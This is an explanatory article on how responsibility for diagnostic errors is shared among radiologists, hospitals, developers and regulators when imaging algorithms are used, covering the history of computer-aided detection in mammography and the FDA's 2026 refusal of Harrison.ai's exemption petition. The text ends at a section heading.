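# How Radiologists and Diagnostic Algorithms Share Responsibility in Clinical Practice

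## How a scan becomes a signed report, and where algorithms enter

Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses and monitors disease with images, such as X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Radiologists are the physicians who interpret those images and write up their conclusions in a report, which another doctor uses to decide on treatment. Since the late 1990s, software has taken on parts of this work. It marks suspicious spots, estimates the chance that a lump is malignant, moves urgent scans up the queue and, in a few settings, returns a normal result that no radiologist has checked.

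A radiologist still signs nearly every report. When the radiologist accepts a wrong finding from the software or rejects a correct one, somebody has to work out who could have caught the mistake and who should answer for it. The answers depend largely on where in the process the software is used.

### One scan, from request to treatment

Suppose a man of sixty arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The doctor suspects a blood clot in his lungs and requests a chest CT. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *The diagnostic radiology life cycle* (2025), sets out the steps that follow in a UK hospital. Staff in the radiology department check the request, choose how to scan the patient and decide whether the likely benefit justifies the radiation, a decision UK law reserves for a human. A radiographer takes the images, checks that they are good enough and sends them to the hospital's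 digital archive. The examination then joins a worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their next case.

Computer-aided triage (CADt) software can analyse each new scan before any radiologist sees it, then change the scan's place in the queue or send an alert. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* describes how images that the algorithm labels positive go ahead of those it labels negative. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines a CADt device in its *Product Classification* database as one that prioritises or notifies and provides no other information from the image. The radiologist therefore learns that a scan may contain a clot but not where the clot is. If the alert moves the man's scan from ninth place to first, eight other patients wait a little longer. If the algorithm misses the clot, the scan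 stays ninth and nothing on the worklist shows the error.

When the radiologist opens the scan, two other kinds of software may help interpret it. The FDA describes computer-aided detection, or CADe, as software that marks or highlights parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. Its examples include programs that mark possible clots on a chest CT and programs that mark nodules, small round spots in the lung that are sometimes cancer. Computer-aided diagnosis, or CADx, also gives a likelihood of disease, or its type, severity or stage. If the man's scan shows a nodule, CADe would circle it, and CADx might add that the probability of malignancy is 70%. A radiologist who thinks the circled spot is a blood vessel can move on fairly easily, but it is harder to do so without responding to the 70% estimate.

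AI results don't always arrive before the radiologist interprets the study. *AI for Radiology* (Tejani, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), a primer for practising radiologists, discusses why a result may be missing at that point. A radiologist who signs the report before the software's circle appears has neither followed nor contradicted the software, but a patient's lawyer who later finds the circle in the archive may disagree.

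The radiologist then dictates the findings, a diagnosis where possible, and advice on next steps. In the United States, the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2020) treats the final report as the definitive record of the examination and requires it to come from the interpreting physician. The college doesn't want nurses or technologists to interpret images, even in a draft that only a radiologist will see. Emergency patients often can't wait for the final report, so a preliminary one may go out first. If the final report differs in a way that matters, the radiologist should make sure the treating doctor is told, and record this.

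The emergency doctor reads the result only now, and starts the man on a blood thinner. This step can fail too, and the American college says that the doctor who ordered the scan shares responsibility for obtaining the result and acting on it.

In autonomous reporting, the software issues a result for an examination that no radiologist reads. The obvious candidates are normal scans in screening programmes, which are numerous and tedious to read. Vara, a Berlin company with European certification for software of this kind, says around 97% of screening mammograms are normal. The word "triage" has two meanings here. Vara sells its product as "Autonomous Triage", and the FDA's guidance on CADe uses "computer-triage" for software that picks out normal scans so that no clinician need look at them. With a CADt device, a radiologist still reads every scan, and the software changes only when that happens.

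### One reader or two

Unlike the man with the clot, a woman who attends breast screening usually has no symptoms, and the people reading her mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) are looking for a disease that very few of the women screened have. Tired readers miss cancers under those conditions, so European programmes commonly use double reading, in which two readers each judge the mammogram normal or suspicious. If both find it normal, the woman gets a letter saying so. If they disagree, and in many programmes also if both find it suspicious, the case goes to a consensus discussion or an arbitrator, who decides whether to recall her for further tests. *Breast cancer screening*, from the European Commission's breast cancer initiative (ECIBC), suggests this kind of double reading for organised programmes.

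The same algorithm, with the same accuracy, can add or remove a safeguard in breast screening, depending on how it is used. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and decides alone, so adding an algorithm gives the woman a check she did not have before. In a European programme with two readers, it is tempting to replace one of them with the algorithm, but this removes a person who might have caught an error.

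### How many radiologists use it

Every UK radiology department answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Three quarters used AI in some form, up from 69% a year earlier, according to the college's summary, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. AI helped to interpret images in 58% of departments, prioritised them in 26% and drafted reports in 11%. Among departments that used it for interpretation, 13% said it had reduced their workload and 15% said it had increased it.

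American figures are less complete. AuntMinnie reported in August 2026, in *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*, that about 47% of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging said they had implemented cancer-detection AI.

Counts of departments that use AI overstate how many radiologists work with it day to day. A hospital with one AI stroke program counts as a user even if most of its radiologists never see the output. HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists* (2025) reports that a teleradiology company surveyed 708 radiologists in 50 countries, and 57% said they did not use AI routinely. The survey is at least a year old and its respondents may not be typical, but the gap between departmental and individual use is large enough to take seriously.

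### Causing an error, preventing it, answering for it

"Responsible" can mean at least three things here, and arguments about AI in radiology often switch between them. A person or machine can be responsible for an error by having caused it, and a person or institution by having been able to prevent it. Someone can also be held to account for the error, which can mean explaining it to the patient, facing a disciplinary body or paying damages.

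Before diagnostic software, these mostly fell on the same person. A radiologist who overlooked a tumour had caused the error, could have prevented it by looking harder, and answered for it. The case of the man with the clot would be different if the triage algorithm failed to flag his scan and he died after it had waited four hours unopened. The algorithm's miss and the length of the queue would both have contributed to the delay. The radiologist's name would be the one on the report, even though the radiologist had no reason to open that scan before the others and could hardly have prevented the death. The hospital perhaps could have prevented it with more staff, or by testing the software on its own patients before relying on it, and the developer perhaps could have done so with better training data.

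The case is different if a CADe algorithm failed to mark a nodule and the radiologist missed it too. The lack of a mark may explain why the radiologist missed the nodule, but the whole image was on the screen, and the radiologist could have seen it without help.

Four parties recur in these disputes. The radiologist reads the scan and signs the report. The hospital buys the software, connects it to the worklist, decides who sees its output and sets how many scans a radiologist must read per shift. The developer trains the algorithm, chooses the threshold at which it flags a scan and writes the instructions for use. The regulator decides whether the developer may sell it. In the United States, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), developers must also report adverse events and follow manufacturing-quality rules, and most AI devices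 reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the developer to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, and radiology is one of the three fields that account for most of them.

In a survey led by Hayley Briody of Beaumont Hospital in Dublin, many patients blamed both the AI and the radiologist for incorrect results, as AuntMinnie reported in *Most patients want to know if AI being used for imaging reports*. An algorithm can't pay damages, so in practice blaming the AI means blaming whoever made it, bought it or relied on it.

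A patient who sues a radiologist for negligence has to establish four elements:

- **Duty:** the radiologist owed the patient a duty of care.
- **Breach:** the radiologist fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done.
- **Causation:** the breach caused the harm. A missed tumour that would have killed the patient just as soon after a prompt diagnosis may fail here.
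- **Damage:** the patient suffered a harm that the law compensates.

Algorithms complicate the question of breach most, because nobody has settled what a reasonably competent radiologist does with a flag. Professional guidance is of limited help. The American College of Radiology says that its documents do not set a legal standard of care, and it cites a 2013 decision in which the Iowa Supreme Court declined to read one of them as a national standard. It also cites a concurring opinion in a 2003 Arizona appeal that found such publications useful in working out what the standard is. A future guideline on AI flags would probably have the same status, quoted by lawyers at trial but not binding on the court.

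### When the algorithm is right, and when it is wrong

A radiologist *defers* by adopting the algorithm's output, with or without looking at the scan independently, and *overrides* by reaching and recording a conclusion that contradicts it. Deferring to a correct output puts a correct finding in the report, but deferring to a wrong one lets the error through. Overriding a wrong output keeps the error out of the report, while overriding a correct one introduces an error that was not in the output.

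A signed report may not show whether the radiologist deferred to the software. One who studied the image for two minutes and agreed with the software may sign the same sentence as one who only glanced at the software's result. Overriding the software can leave a clearer record. One radiologist told the Royal College of Radiologists that they check the AI's reading of acute stroke scans, often find it incorrect, and then have to explain this in the report. That takes time, but it lets anyone who reviews the case later examine the radiologist's reason.

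How often each situation comes up depends on the algorithm's accuracy and how common the disease is. In an invented example, 60 of 10,000 women screened have breast cancer. The algorithm's *sensitivity*, the share of women with cancer whom it flags, is 80%, so it flags 48 of the 60 and misses 12. Its *specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom it leaves unflagged, is 95%, so it leaves 9,443 of the other 9,940 women unflagged and flags 497.

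| Algorithm's output | Women | If the radiologist defers | If the radiologist overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: flag, cancer present | 48 | Recall finds the cancer | Radiologist misses the cancer |
| Wrong: flag, no cancer | 497 | Needless recall | Woman avoids a needless recall |
| Right: no flag, no cancer | 9,443 | Correct normal result | Needless recall |
| Wrong: no flag, cancer present | 12 | Both miss the cancer | Radiologist catches the cancer |

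Sensitivity and specificity are calculated separately for women with cancer and women without it. A radiologist reading a scan doesn't yet know which group the woman belongs to, and needs to know how likely cancer is given a flag or no flag. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged women who have cancer (48 of 545, or about 9%). The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the share of flagged women who don't have cancer (497 of 545, or about 91%). The *false omission rate* (FOR) is the share of unflagged women who have cancer (12 of 9,455, or about 0.13%).

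It can seem odd that an algorithm with 95% specificity is wrong nine times out of ten when it raises a flag. The reason is that healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 166 to one, so a small error rate among the healthy swamps a high success rate among the ill. Writing *p* for the share of women who have cancer:

FDR = (1 − specificity)(1 − *p*) ÷ [(1 − specificity)(1 − *p*) + sensitivity × *p*]

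With *p* at 0.6%, this comes to 0.0497 ÷ 0.0545, the 91% above. In a clinic where one woman in ten has cancer, the same algorithm's FDR falls to 36% and its FOR rises to about 2.3%. A hospital that quotes a developer's FDR without asking which patients it came from may be badly misled.

Because 91% of the flags in the example are false, most dismissals will be correct, and an override alone is weak evidence that a radiologist was careless. Competent readers have to override the software often, or they would recall ten healthy women for every one with cancer, and this work is tiring. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News, in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), that detection and triage algorithms can slow radiologists down, because someone has to track down every detection and sort the false from the true. In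 the example, that means checking 545 flags to find 48 cancers.

But a flagged woman still has about a 9% chance of cancer, compared with 0.6% for the average woman in the programme and 0.13% for a woman with no flag. A radiologist who dismissed every flag without looking at the image would be right 91% of the time but would miss all 48 of the cancers that the software had found. So the high FDR justifies dismissing a flag only if the radiologist looked at the marked spot and had some reason to think it harmless, such as an identical appearance on a mammogram from five years before.

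Courts will see a skewed sample of these decisions. Suppose a careful radiologist dismisses 450 of the 545 flags and 5 of those women turn out to have cancer. The radiologist was right in 445 cases, or 99%, but only the five women with cancer might sue, and each can show a jury an image with her tumour circled.

The FOR needs similar caution. In screening, a negative from almost anything is usually right, and a worthless program that never flagged anyone would have an FOR of 0.6%. "The software found nothing either" is therefore a weaker defence than it sounds, even when the software's negatives are wrong only once in 788 times.

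Such figures depend on how the tester decides whether the algorithm was right. The FDA's guidance on CADe lists several ways to decide whether a mark has hit its target, such as whether its centre falls inside the true lesion or how far the two areas overlap. It also lists several ways to establish the truth, from biopsy to the opinion of other clinicians. A flag in the correct breast but the wrong corner counts as a success under some rules and a failure under others. The figures in the example also describe only the algorithm. They don't show how many of the 48 cancers the radiologist would have found anyway, or how many of the 12 the radiologist would still find after the software had marked the image as normal. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes that most published studies also test algorithms in isolation, without the radiologists who will use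 them.

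## Computer-aided detection in American mammography, 1998 to 2018

Breast screening in the United States was the first part of radiology to adopt a diagnostic algorithm on a large scale. The FDA approved the first product for computer-aided detection (CADe, or CAD in papers from the period) in 1998. Ten years later, radiologists used CADe on about three quarters of the screening mammograms of women in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The software's marks were expected to help radiologists find some cancers they would miss when reading alone, but two large evaluations found no clear rise in the number of cancers detected.

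### What the ImageChecker marked

R2 Technology, a Californian company, sold the first product as the M1000 ImageChecker. It digitized the developed film with a laser scanner and searched for two patterns. One was a cluster of tiny bright specks of calcium (*calcifications*), which can be an early sign of cancer. The other was a dense patch (*mass*), sometimes with lines radiating from it. Hologic later took over the product, and its manual, *Understanding R2 ImageChecker 9.1* (2008), lists a triangle as the symbol for calcifications and an asterisk for a mass. The program could not compare a mammogram with the woman's previous one. Dense breast tissue, which hides tumours from radiologists, also made the software less sensitive.

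A second check is most useful if it misses different cases from the first, but early evidence suggested that this software often missed the same ones as radiologists. The evidence comes from the FDA's summary for MammoReader, a rival it approved in 2002, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes on its page *SECOND LOOK*. Panels of three radiologists reviewed 327 mammograms that had been read as negative before the women's cancers were found. MammoReader marked 39 of the 53 lesions (74%) that all three thought had deserved action, but only 26 of the 56 (46%) that just one did, so it did worst on the lesions radiologists were most likely to pass over.

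### The reader-first rule

According to the FDA (1998), a radiologist using the ImageChecker should review the films in the usual way, switch on the marks, and then check the marked areas on the original film for anything she overlooked. The approval statement in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database also describes using the marks after the initial reading.

The agency estimated that for every 80 cancers that screening found, it missed another 20. In about half of those 20, the radiologist had overlooked a visible sign, and in the other half the sign looked benign. The software's marks could plausibly help with the ten oversights, but much less with the ten misjudgements, because marking a spot does not change how benign it looks. The manufacturer's studies estimated the improvement at almost 8 cancers per 100. To achieve that, the software would have had to mark nearly all the overlooked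 cancers, and the radiologist would have had to act on the mark each time.

The 2008 manual also warns that the software does not mark every lesion and that a user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" because it is unmarked. Radiologists may therefore use the software to add concerns but not to dismiss them. A radiologist who follows these instructions will still find every cancer she would have found alone. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) quotes the original ImageChecker labelling as saying that the potential for missed lesions does not increase when the radiologist uses the device as labelled. This assurance was convenient for the developer, which could attribute any increase in misses to a failure to follow the instructions.

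### Medicare pays, and use spreads

Approval alone did little to increase sales. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), radiologists used the software on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. By then Congress had required Medicare to cover the software, and in 2002 the agency that runs Medicare raised the payment. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. In the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of registries that link mammograms to cancer records, digital mammograms read with the software rose from 5% of all screening mammograms in 2003 to 83% in 2012. Some of that growth came from the move from film to digital imaging, which made the software easier to run.

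By 2015 Medicare was paying roughly $7 per examination for the software, and many private insurers were paying more than $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated the total at over $400 million a year. Clinics earned the fee by running the program, whether or not its marks helped anyone find a cancer.

### Two evaluations in ordinary clinics

In 2007 a team under Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published the first large study of the software in everyday use. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* reported that the study covered 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002, and more than 222,000 women. Seven of the facilities introduced the ImageChecker during those years, so the team could compare their results before and after, and with those of the 36 facilities that never used it.

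After the seven facilities adopted the software, they recalled 13.2% of women, up from 10.1%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found hardly changed. Fenton's team estimated that the software led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. That cancer might be ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which is much less aggressive than invasive cancer. DCIS often shows up as calcifications, which the software was good at marking, and DCIS rose from 28% to 37% of detected cancers.

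The study measured false alarms much better than missed cancers. Only 156 women with cancer were screened at a facility while it was using the software, too few to tell whether the apparent rise in sensitivity was real. Fenton and colleagues later studied 1.6 million mammograms from seven states, and *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) reported much the same result, with lower specificity and similar sensitivity for invasive cancer.

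Lehman and colleagues then compared readings with and without the software, using only digital mammograms. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read 495,818 examinations with the software and 129,807 without it. The researchers used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

| Measure | Fenton's team: seven facilities before | Fenton's team: same facilities after | Lehman and colleagues: without software | Lehman and colleagues: with software |
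|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The extra recalls of the early years do not appear in the later data. One plausible reason is that radiologists had learned to disregard the marks. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study of digital mammograms, which concluded that the marks did not influence radiologists in either direction. If so, insurers were paying for a second check that radiologists ignored.

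Of the 271 radiologists in the same paper, 107 read some mammograms with the software and some without, often because they worked at more than one site. Comparing each of them with themselves removes the possibility that better radiologists happened to work without the software. More worryingly, their sensitivity was lower with the software (83.3%) than without it (89.6%), and their odds of catching a given cancer were roughly half as high (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

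Lehman and colleagues rightly advise caution about this subgroup. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 examinations without the software. At the study's overall rate of about five cancers per 1,000, these would include about 230 cancers, so a gap of six percentage points amounts to about fifteen cancers. The examinations with and without the software were also of different women, and in many cases took place at different clinics. The result would be easy to dismiss on its own, but there is another reason to expect it.

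### Cancers without a mark

A group at City University in London had found such a reason a decade earlier. It started from a British trial in which 50 professionals read 180 cases with and without the ImageChecker. On average, the software made no significant difference. The trial contained few cancers that the software had missed, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled a set with many for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Of its 60 cases, 30 were cancers. The software had marked 10 of them correctly, put its marks in the wrong place on 11, and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's output, and 19 different readers later saw them without it.

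| What the software did with the cancer | Correct recalls with the software | Correct recalls without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. When Alberdi and colleagues left these out, the figures for unmarked cancers were 33% with the software and 54% without it, still a large difference.

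The group did not assign readers to the two conditions at random, because it thought of the second study only after seeing the poor results of the first. The readers with the software also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers and recalled fewer healthy women, so they may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That could explain part of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers, but probably not all of it, since the gap on marked ones was only 9 points. The readers with the software were not obviously the weaker group either, since 12 of the 20 were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. However, the set of cases was unlike any a clinic would see, since half were cancers and the software failed on two thirds of those.

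Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which a missing mark could lead to a missed cancer. A reader may search an unmarked mammogram less thoroughly. Or the reader may notice something ambiguous, see that the software has not marked it, and decide that it is harmless, which the manual forbids. The inference has some basis, because the software puts false marks on so many normal mammograms that the absence of marks is informative, perhaps more so than their presence. An American reader study led by Stephen Taplin also suggests that missing marks can influence readers. Patient Care Online's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* reported no overall effect on the detection of cancer, but Lehman and colleagues note that Taplin's readers were less likely to call a visible mass abnormal when it had no mark.

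Readers in the original British trial differed in ways the average did not show. Povyakalo and colleagues scored each of the 50 readers by the share of cancers they recalled minus the share of healthy women they recalled, both without the software. A reader who recalled 80% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy women would score 0.6. For the 44 lower-scoring readers, the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers. For the six best readers, it lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points on the 15 hardest, or about two more missed cancers each. The size of the harm is uncertain because the researchers chose these cut-offs after looking at the data and the top group had only six readers. Still, the finding gives hospitals reason to doubt that their most experienced radiologists will catch what the software misses.

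### Why reading first was not enough

The reader-first rule relied on radiologists to complete a full search, examine each mark with an open mind, and ignore the absence of marks. False marks made it very hard to keep an open mind. Hologic's 2008 settings produced between 1.0 and 2.0 false marks per case, and MammoReader averaged 3.3 on cases without cancer. Lehman and colleagues consider the most optimistic view of the technology, in which it raises sensitivity by 20%. It would then help detect one more cancer per 1,000 women, but would also produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms a year would have to dismiss at least 10,000 false marks to find five more cancers.

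Radiologists who dismiss marks at that rate will dismiss some correct ones. Those in a University of Chicago study rejected 70% of the correct marks, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*.

The rule also made readings longer, because radiologists had to take a second look at every marked area after a complete first reading. The easiest way to make up the time was to search less carefully the first time. Lehman and colleagues mention shorter searches for faint calcifications as a possible advantage of the software, but a radiologist gains that advantage only by letting the program do part of the search, which means the first reading is no longer independent.

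Nobody could check whether radiologists were dismissing shadows because the software had not marked them. The approval statement does not ask the radiologist to write down an opinion before switching on the marks. If she noticed a shadow, saw no asterisk and dismissed it, the file would contain the same normal report as if she had never noticed it. Some clinics may not even have kept the marks. AuntMinnie's *CAD marks to save or not to save* covered a dispute at a 2005 conference in Berlin over whether radiologists could discard them after reporting. Matthew Freedman, a Georgetown radiologist and expert witness, said that no malpractice case over a missed breast cancer had depended on the marks, though AuntMinnie doubted that this was entirely correct.

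### The case for the software

Defenders of computer-aided detection said that its critics had tested old programs on old films. That was a fair criticism of Fenton's first study, whose data end in 2002. It is less fair to Lehman and colleagues, who used digital images and found no difference when they excluded each radiologist's first year with the software. Neither study shows how well later programs work.

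A better objection is that neither study was randomised, so clinics might have run the software on the more difficult mammograms, as Lehman and colleagues acknowledge. But 82 of the radiologists they studied always used it and 82 never did, which leaves little room for choosing case by case. The researchers also adjusted for the women's age and other traits that affect how difficult a mammogram is to read.

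Studies in which the radiologist records an opinion before seeing the software's marks, then records any change afterward, did find a benefit. *Despite known clinical value CAD needs more validation*, in Diagnostic Imaging, reports that detection rose by 7% among about 20,000 women when the Elizabeth Wende Breast Clinic used this procedure. Such studies make the radiologist follow the reader-first rule, so they measure the software when used as labelled. Lehman and colleagues measured it as American clinics used it, so both results could be right. The clinic's figure may also overstate the benefit, because a radiologist who knows she will see the marks may search less carefully at first, and the study would then attribute to the software a cancer that she would have found alone.

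The strongest evidence in the software's favour is a large European randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, which concluded that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two readers. The trial did not compare single reading with and without the software, which was the choice American clinics faced.

Another defence was that the users were at fault. Yeager (2012), in *In CAD We Trust*, introduced the subject with the maxim that a tool is only as good as the people who use it. Radiologists could certainly have acted on more marks. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that earlier screening had not caught. With the software, they identified cancer in 42% of their readings of the cancer cases, up from 32%, but they also recalled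 24% of the other cases, up from 17%. In the earlier invented screening programme of 10,000 women, the same changes would mean six more cancers found and about 700 more healthy women recalled. A clinic could reasonably decide that the extra cancers found did not justify the extra recalls. The developer set the rate of false marks, and it seems wrong to put all the blame on radiologists for responding to it predictably.

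Ferris Hall, who wrote an editorial to accompany Fenton's first paper, asked for some patience with computer-aided detection. In remarks reported by MDedge, he noted that screening mammography itself took two to three decades of controversy to prove its worth. That history is a good reason to do more research, but a weak reason for spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on computer-aided detection in the meantime.

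### The end of the separate fee

In a 2015 commentary, which MDedge adapted, Fenton called on Congress to withdraw Medicare coverage of computer-aided detection. Instead, the separate billing codes for the software ended on 1 January 2017, as EmblemHealth (2016), a New York insurer, told its providers. The new mammography codes cover the examination, "including" computer-aided detection when a clinic uses it. Medicare reworded its own codes to match, then adopted the new mammography codes on 1 January 2018, according to Nevada Medicaid's *Replacement of Codes for Analog and Digital Mammography Exams* (2018).

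Clinics could keep using the software but could no longer bill separately for it. The change also made use harder to track, because a claim now looks the same whether or not the program ran. The consortium's 83% figure dates from 2012, and the loss of the separate fee is not enough reason to assume that use collapsed.

Later programs learn from large collections of mammograms instead of relying on features that engineers specified, and many attach a score to a marked spot or to the whole examination. The score lets radiologists pass quickly over weak suspicions, which eases the burden of false marks, but it helps less with cancers that the software fails to flag. *The message matters*, a study of how the wording of prompts affects readers, cites several experiments in which people missed more cancers when a prompt failed than when they had no software. When the FDA moved this kind of software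 into a lower risk class in 2020, it required developers to show that the device improves readers' performance. But the readers in the test must follow the instructions for use, according to the condition reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER*.

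## The FDA's refusal to let radiology AI skip review

Since 2017 the FDA has created four categories for radiology AI that detects, characterises or triages suspected disease, and in all of them a clinician makes the diagnosis. In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the agency to let developers with one cleared product sell others in these categories without a new review. The FDA refused in April 2026, partly because it thought radiologists often cannot tell when the software is wrong. This reasoning is awkward for the FDA because its own categories rely on radiologists to make the final decision.

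### Four categories of software

The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices fall into Class II, the middle one. A developer with a new kind of moderate-risk product can apply for *De Novo* classification. Once the FDA has classified a product this way, other developers can use the less burdensome 510(k) route by comparing their products with it, as PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* explains.

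The FDA created three of the categories in less than a year, each through a De Novo decision. QuantX graded suspicious areas on breast MRI scans, ContaCT alerted a specialist when a CT scan suggested a blocked artery in the brain, and OsteoDetect looked for wrist fractures on X-rays. The fourth category dates from 2020, when the FDA moved computer-aided detection, which includes the ImageChecker, down from Class III.

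| Category | First decision | What the software does | What the regulation leaves to the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADx | QuantX, July 2017 | Characterises a lesion as suspicious for cancer | Decisions about diagnosis and treatment |
| CADt | ContaCT, February 2018 | Alerts clinicians to an urgent scan | Reading every scan, since the software may not mark a location or take a case out of the queue |
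| CADe/x (combined) | OsteoDetect, May 2018 | Finds, locates and characterises an abnormality | A complete review of the image, and the diagnosis |
| CADe | Reclassified in January 2020 | Marks places that may be abnormal | The radiologist's own review, and any diagnosis |

None of the four categories permits software to issue a normal result by itself, which Vara's European certification allows. But the wording limits only what a developer may claim for a product. A radiologist who glances at the image and copies a CADx score into her report still counts, under the category's definition, as having made the diagnosis herself.

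Radiology accounts for most of the FDA's work on AI. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) put its share at more than 75% of over 1,000 authorised devices. The total has grown to about 1,450, so nearly 1,100 are for radiology if that share has held. Many of these sharpen images or measure organs, and fall outside the four categories. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

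### What Harrison.ai asked for

Harrison.ai won its first 510(k) clearance in 2022 and eight more after that, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. Its petition, which the consultancy Rubrum Advising submitted, asked for a partial exemption covering all four categories. A company with one CADt clearance could have sold any later CADt product without a 510(k). A company with a clearance in any of the other three categories could have sold later products in all three without one. For example, the developer of a cleared program that marks nodules on chest X-rays could have started selling one that grades lesions on breast MRI without first showing the FDA the test results.

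The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) lists the safeguards the company offered in return. Developers would have to monitor their products after sale and let hospitals export the results. They could sell only to sites that trained their staff, and the main users would have to be able to interpret the images without the device. The existing quality rules and special controls (requirements specific to each category) would stay in force. So Harrison.ai wanted to keep the radiologist as a safeguard and remove the agency's review before sale.

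The law allows such an exemption if a 510(k) is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. The FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, sets out four factors that the agency generally considers, taken from guidance it issued in 1998:

- The device has no significant history of false claims or inherent risks.
- The characteristics it needs in order to work safely are well established.
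- Users will readily detect any change that could affect safety, by looking or by routine testing, before it causes harm. Alternatively, such changes will not materially raise the risk of injury or misdiagnosis.
- Changes are unlikely to move the device into a different class.

The third factor makes sense for a device whose faults are visible, but it is unclear whether a radiologist would notice if software that interprets images got worse.

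The agency also had to answer the petition within 180 days, or the law would treat it as granted. AuntMinnie dates the petition to 21 October 2025, so without an answer the exemption would have taken effect around 19 April 2026.

### The case for the exemption

Harrison.ai mainly argued that American patients were missing out on AI capabilities available abroad. Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that, in the company's view, developers often sell a much narrower version of their products in the United States than in Europe because each new use needs its own clearance. The petition reproduced a chart by the radiologist Keith Dreyer that compared the findings AI could report in the US with those it could report in Britain, the EU and Asia.

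This is a serious argument, because the harm from lacking software is hard to see. If a radiologist overlooks a fracture that a program could have flagged, nobody reports the hospital's lack of that program as a cause. But whether European patients are better off with more products available depends on how well the extra products work, which a review is supposed to find out.

The American Hospital Association had made a similar complaint in separate comments to the FDA. It said that more than 96% of AI devices reach the market by the 510(k) route and that this limits how many uses a developer can seek at once, according to 24x7, a trade magazine. The association suggested that detailed plans for monitoring devices after sale could streamline clearance.

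Evidence from the opposing side also supports Harrison.ai's case. RSNA wrote that many practices find AI models do not perform as expected on their own patients, and so have to test them locally. If a hospital can't tell from FDA clearance how well a program will work there, it may learn more from monitoring the program in use than from a review before sale. However, this is a better argument for adding monitoring to the review than for giving up the review.

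It is also unclear how much delay the exemption would have removed. While the petition was pending, the FDA cleared a Harrison.ai triage product, Annalise Enterprise, 95 days after receiving the application. Gathering evidence took additional time and money, which may well be the greater burden, but a responsible developer would need to do much of that testing anyway.

Commenters were more divided than the outcome suggests. Carey reports that most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. Innolitics (2026) classified 20 of them and counted six in support, six opposed and eight that gave conditional support or asked for changes. The two accounts may differ because Innolitics covered fewer than half of the comments, or because conditional support can easily be counted as either support or opposition.

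In its comment, the American College of Radiology set out ten recommendations in case the FDA granted the petition with modifications, rather than asking the agency to reject it. The college worried that a company might seek an easy "strategic" clearance so that it could use the exemption for a much harder product. It therefore wanted the earlier clearance to be relevant to the new product, so that experience with flat chest X-rays would not exempt a program for three-dimensional CT. It also wanted developers to publish information about exempted products, since the summaries that accompany 510(k) clearances are the main public source on how such devices perform, and to take part in an independent national registry. The registry recommendation may be sound, but the college had an interest in it because it runs such a registry.

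The college's members feared that the exemption would shift the job of checking the software from developers and the FDA to hospitals and radiologists, who get no dedicated payment for it. A large teaching hospital might manage this, but a small practice would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. Some members also worried about lawsuits. The college thought an exemption might indirectly affect what courts expect of a competent radiologist, though it would not change the law of negligence.

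RSNA opposed the petition outright. It warned that radiology AI can fail silently, producing normal-looking output while missing disease or putting urgent scans in the wrong order.

### Why one clearance does not vouch for the next

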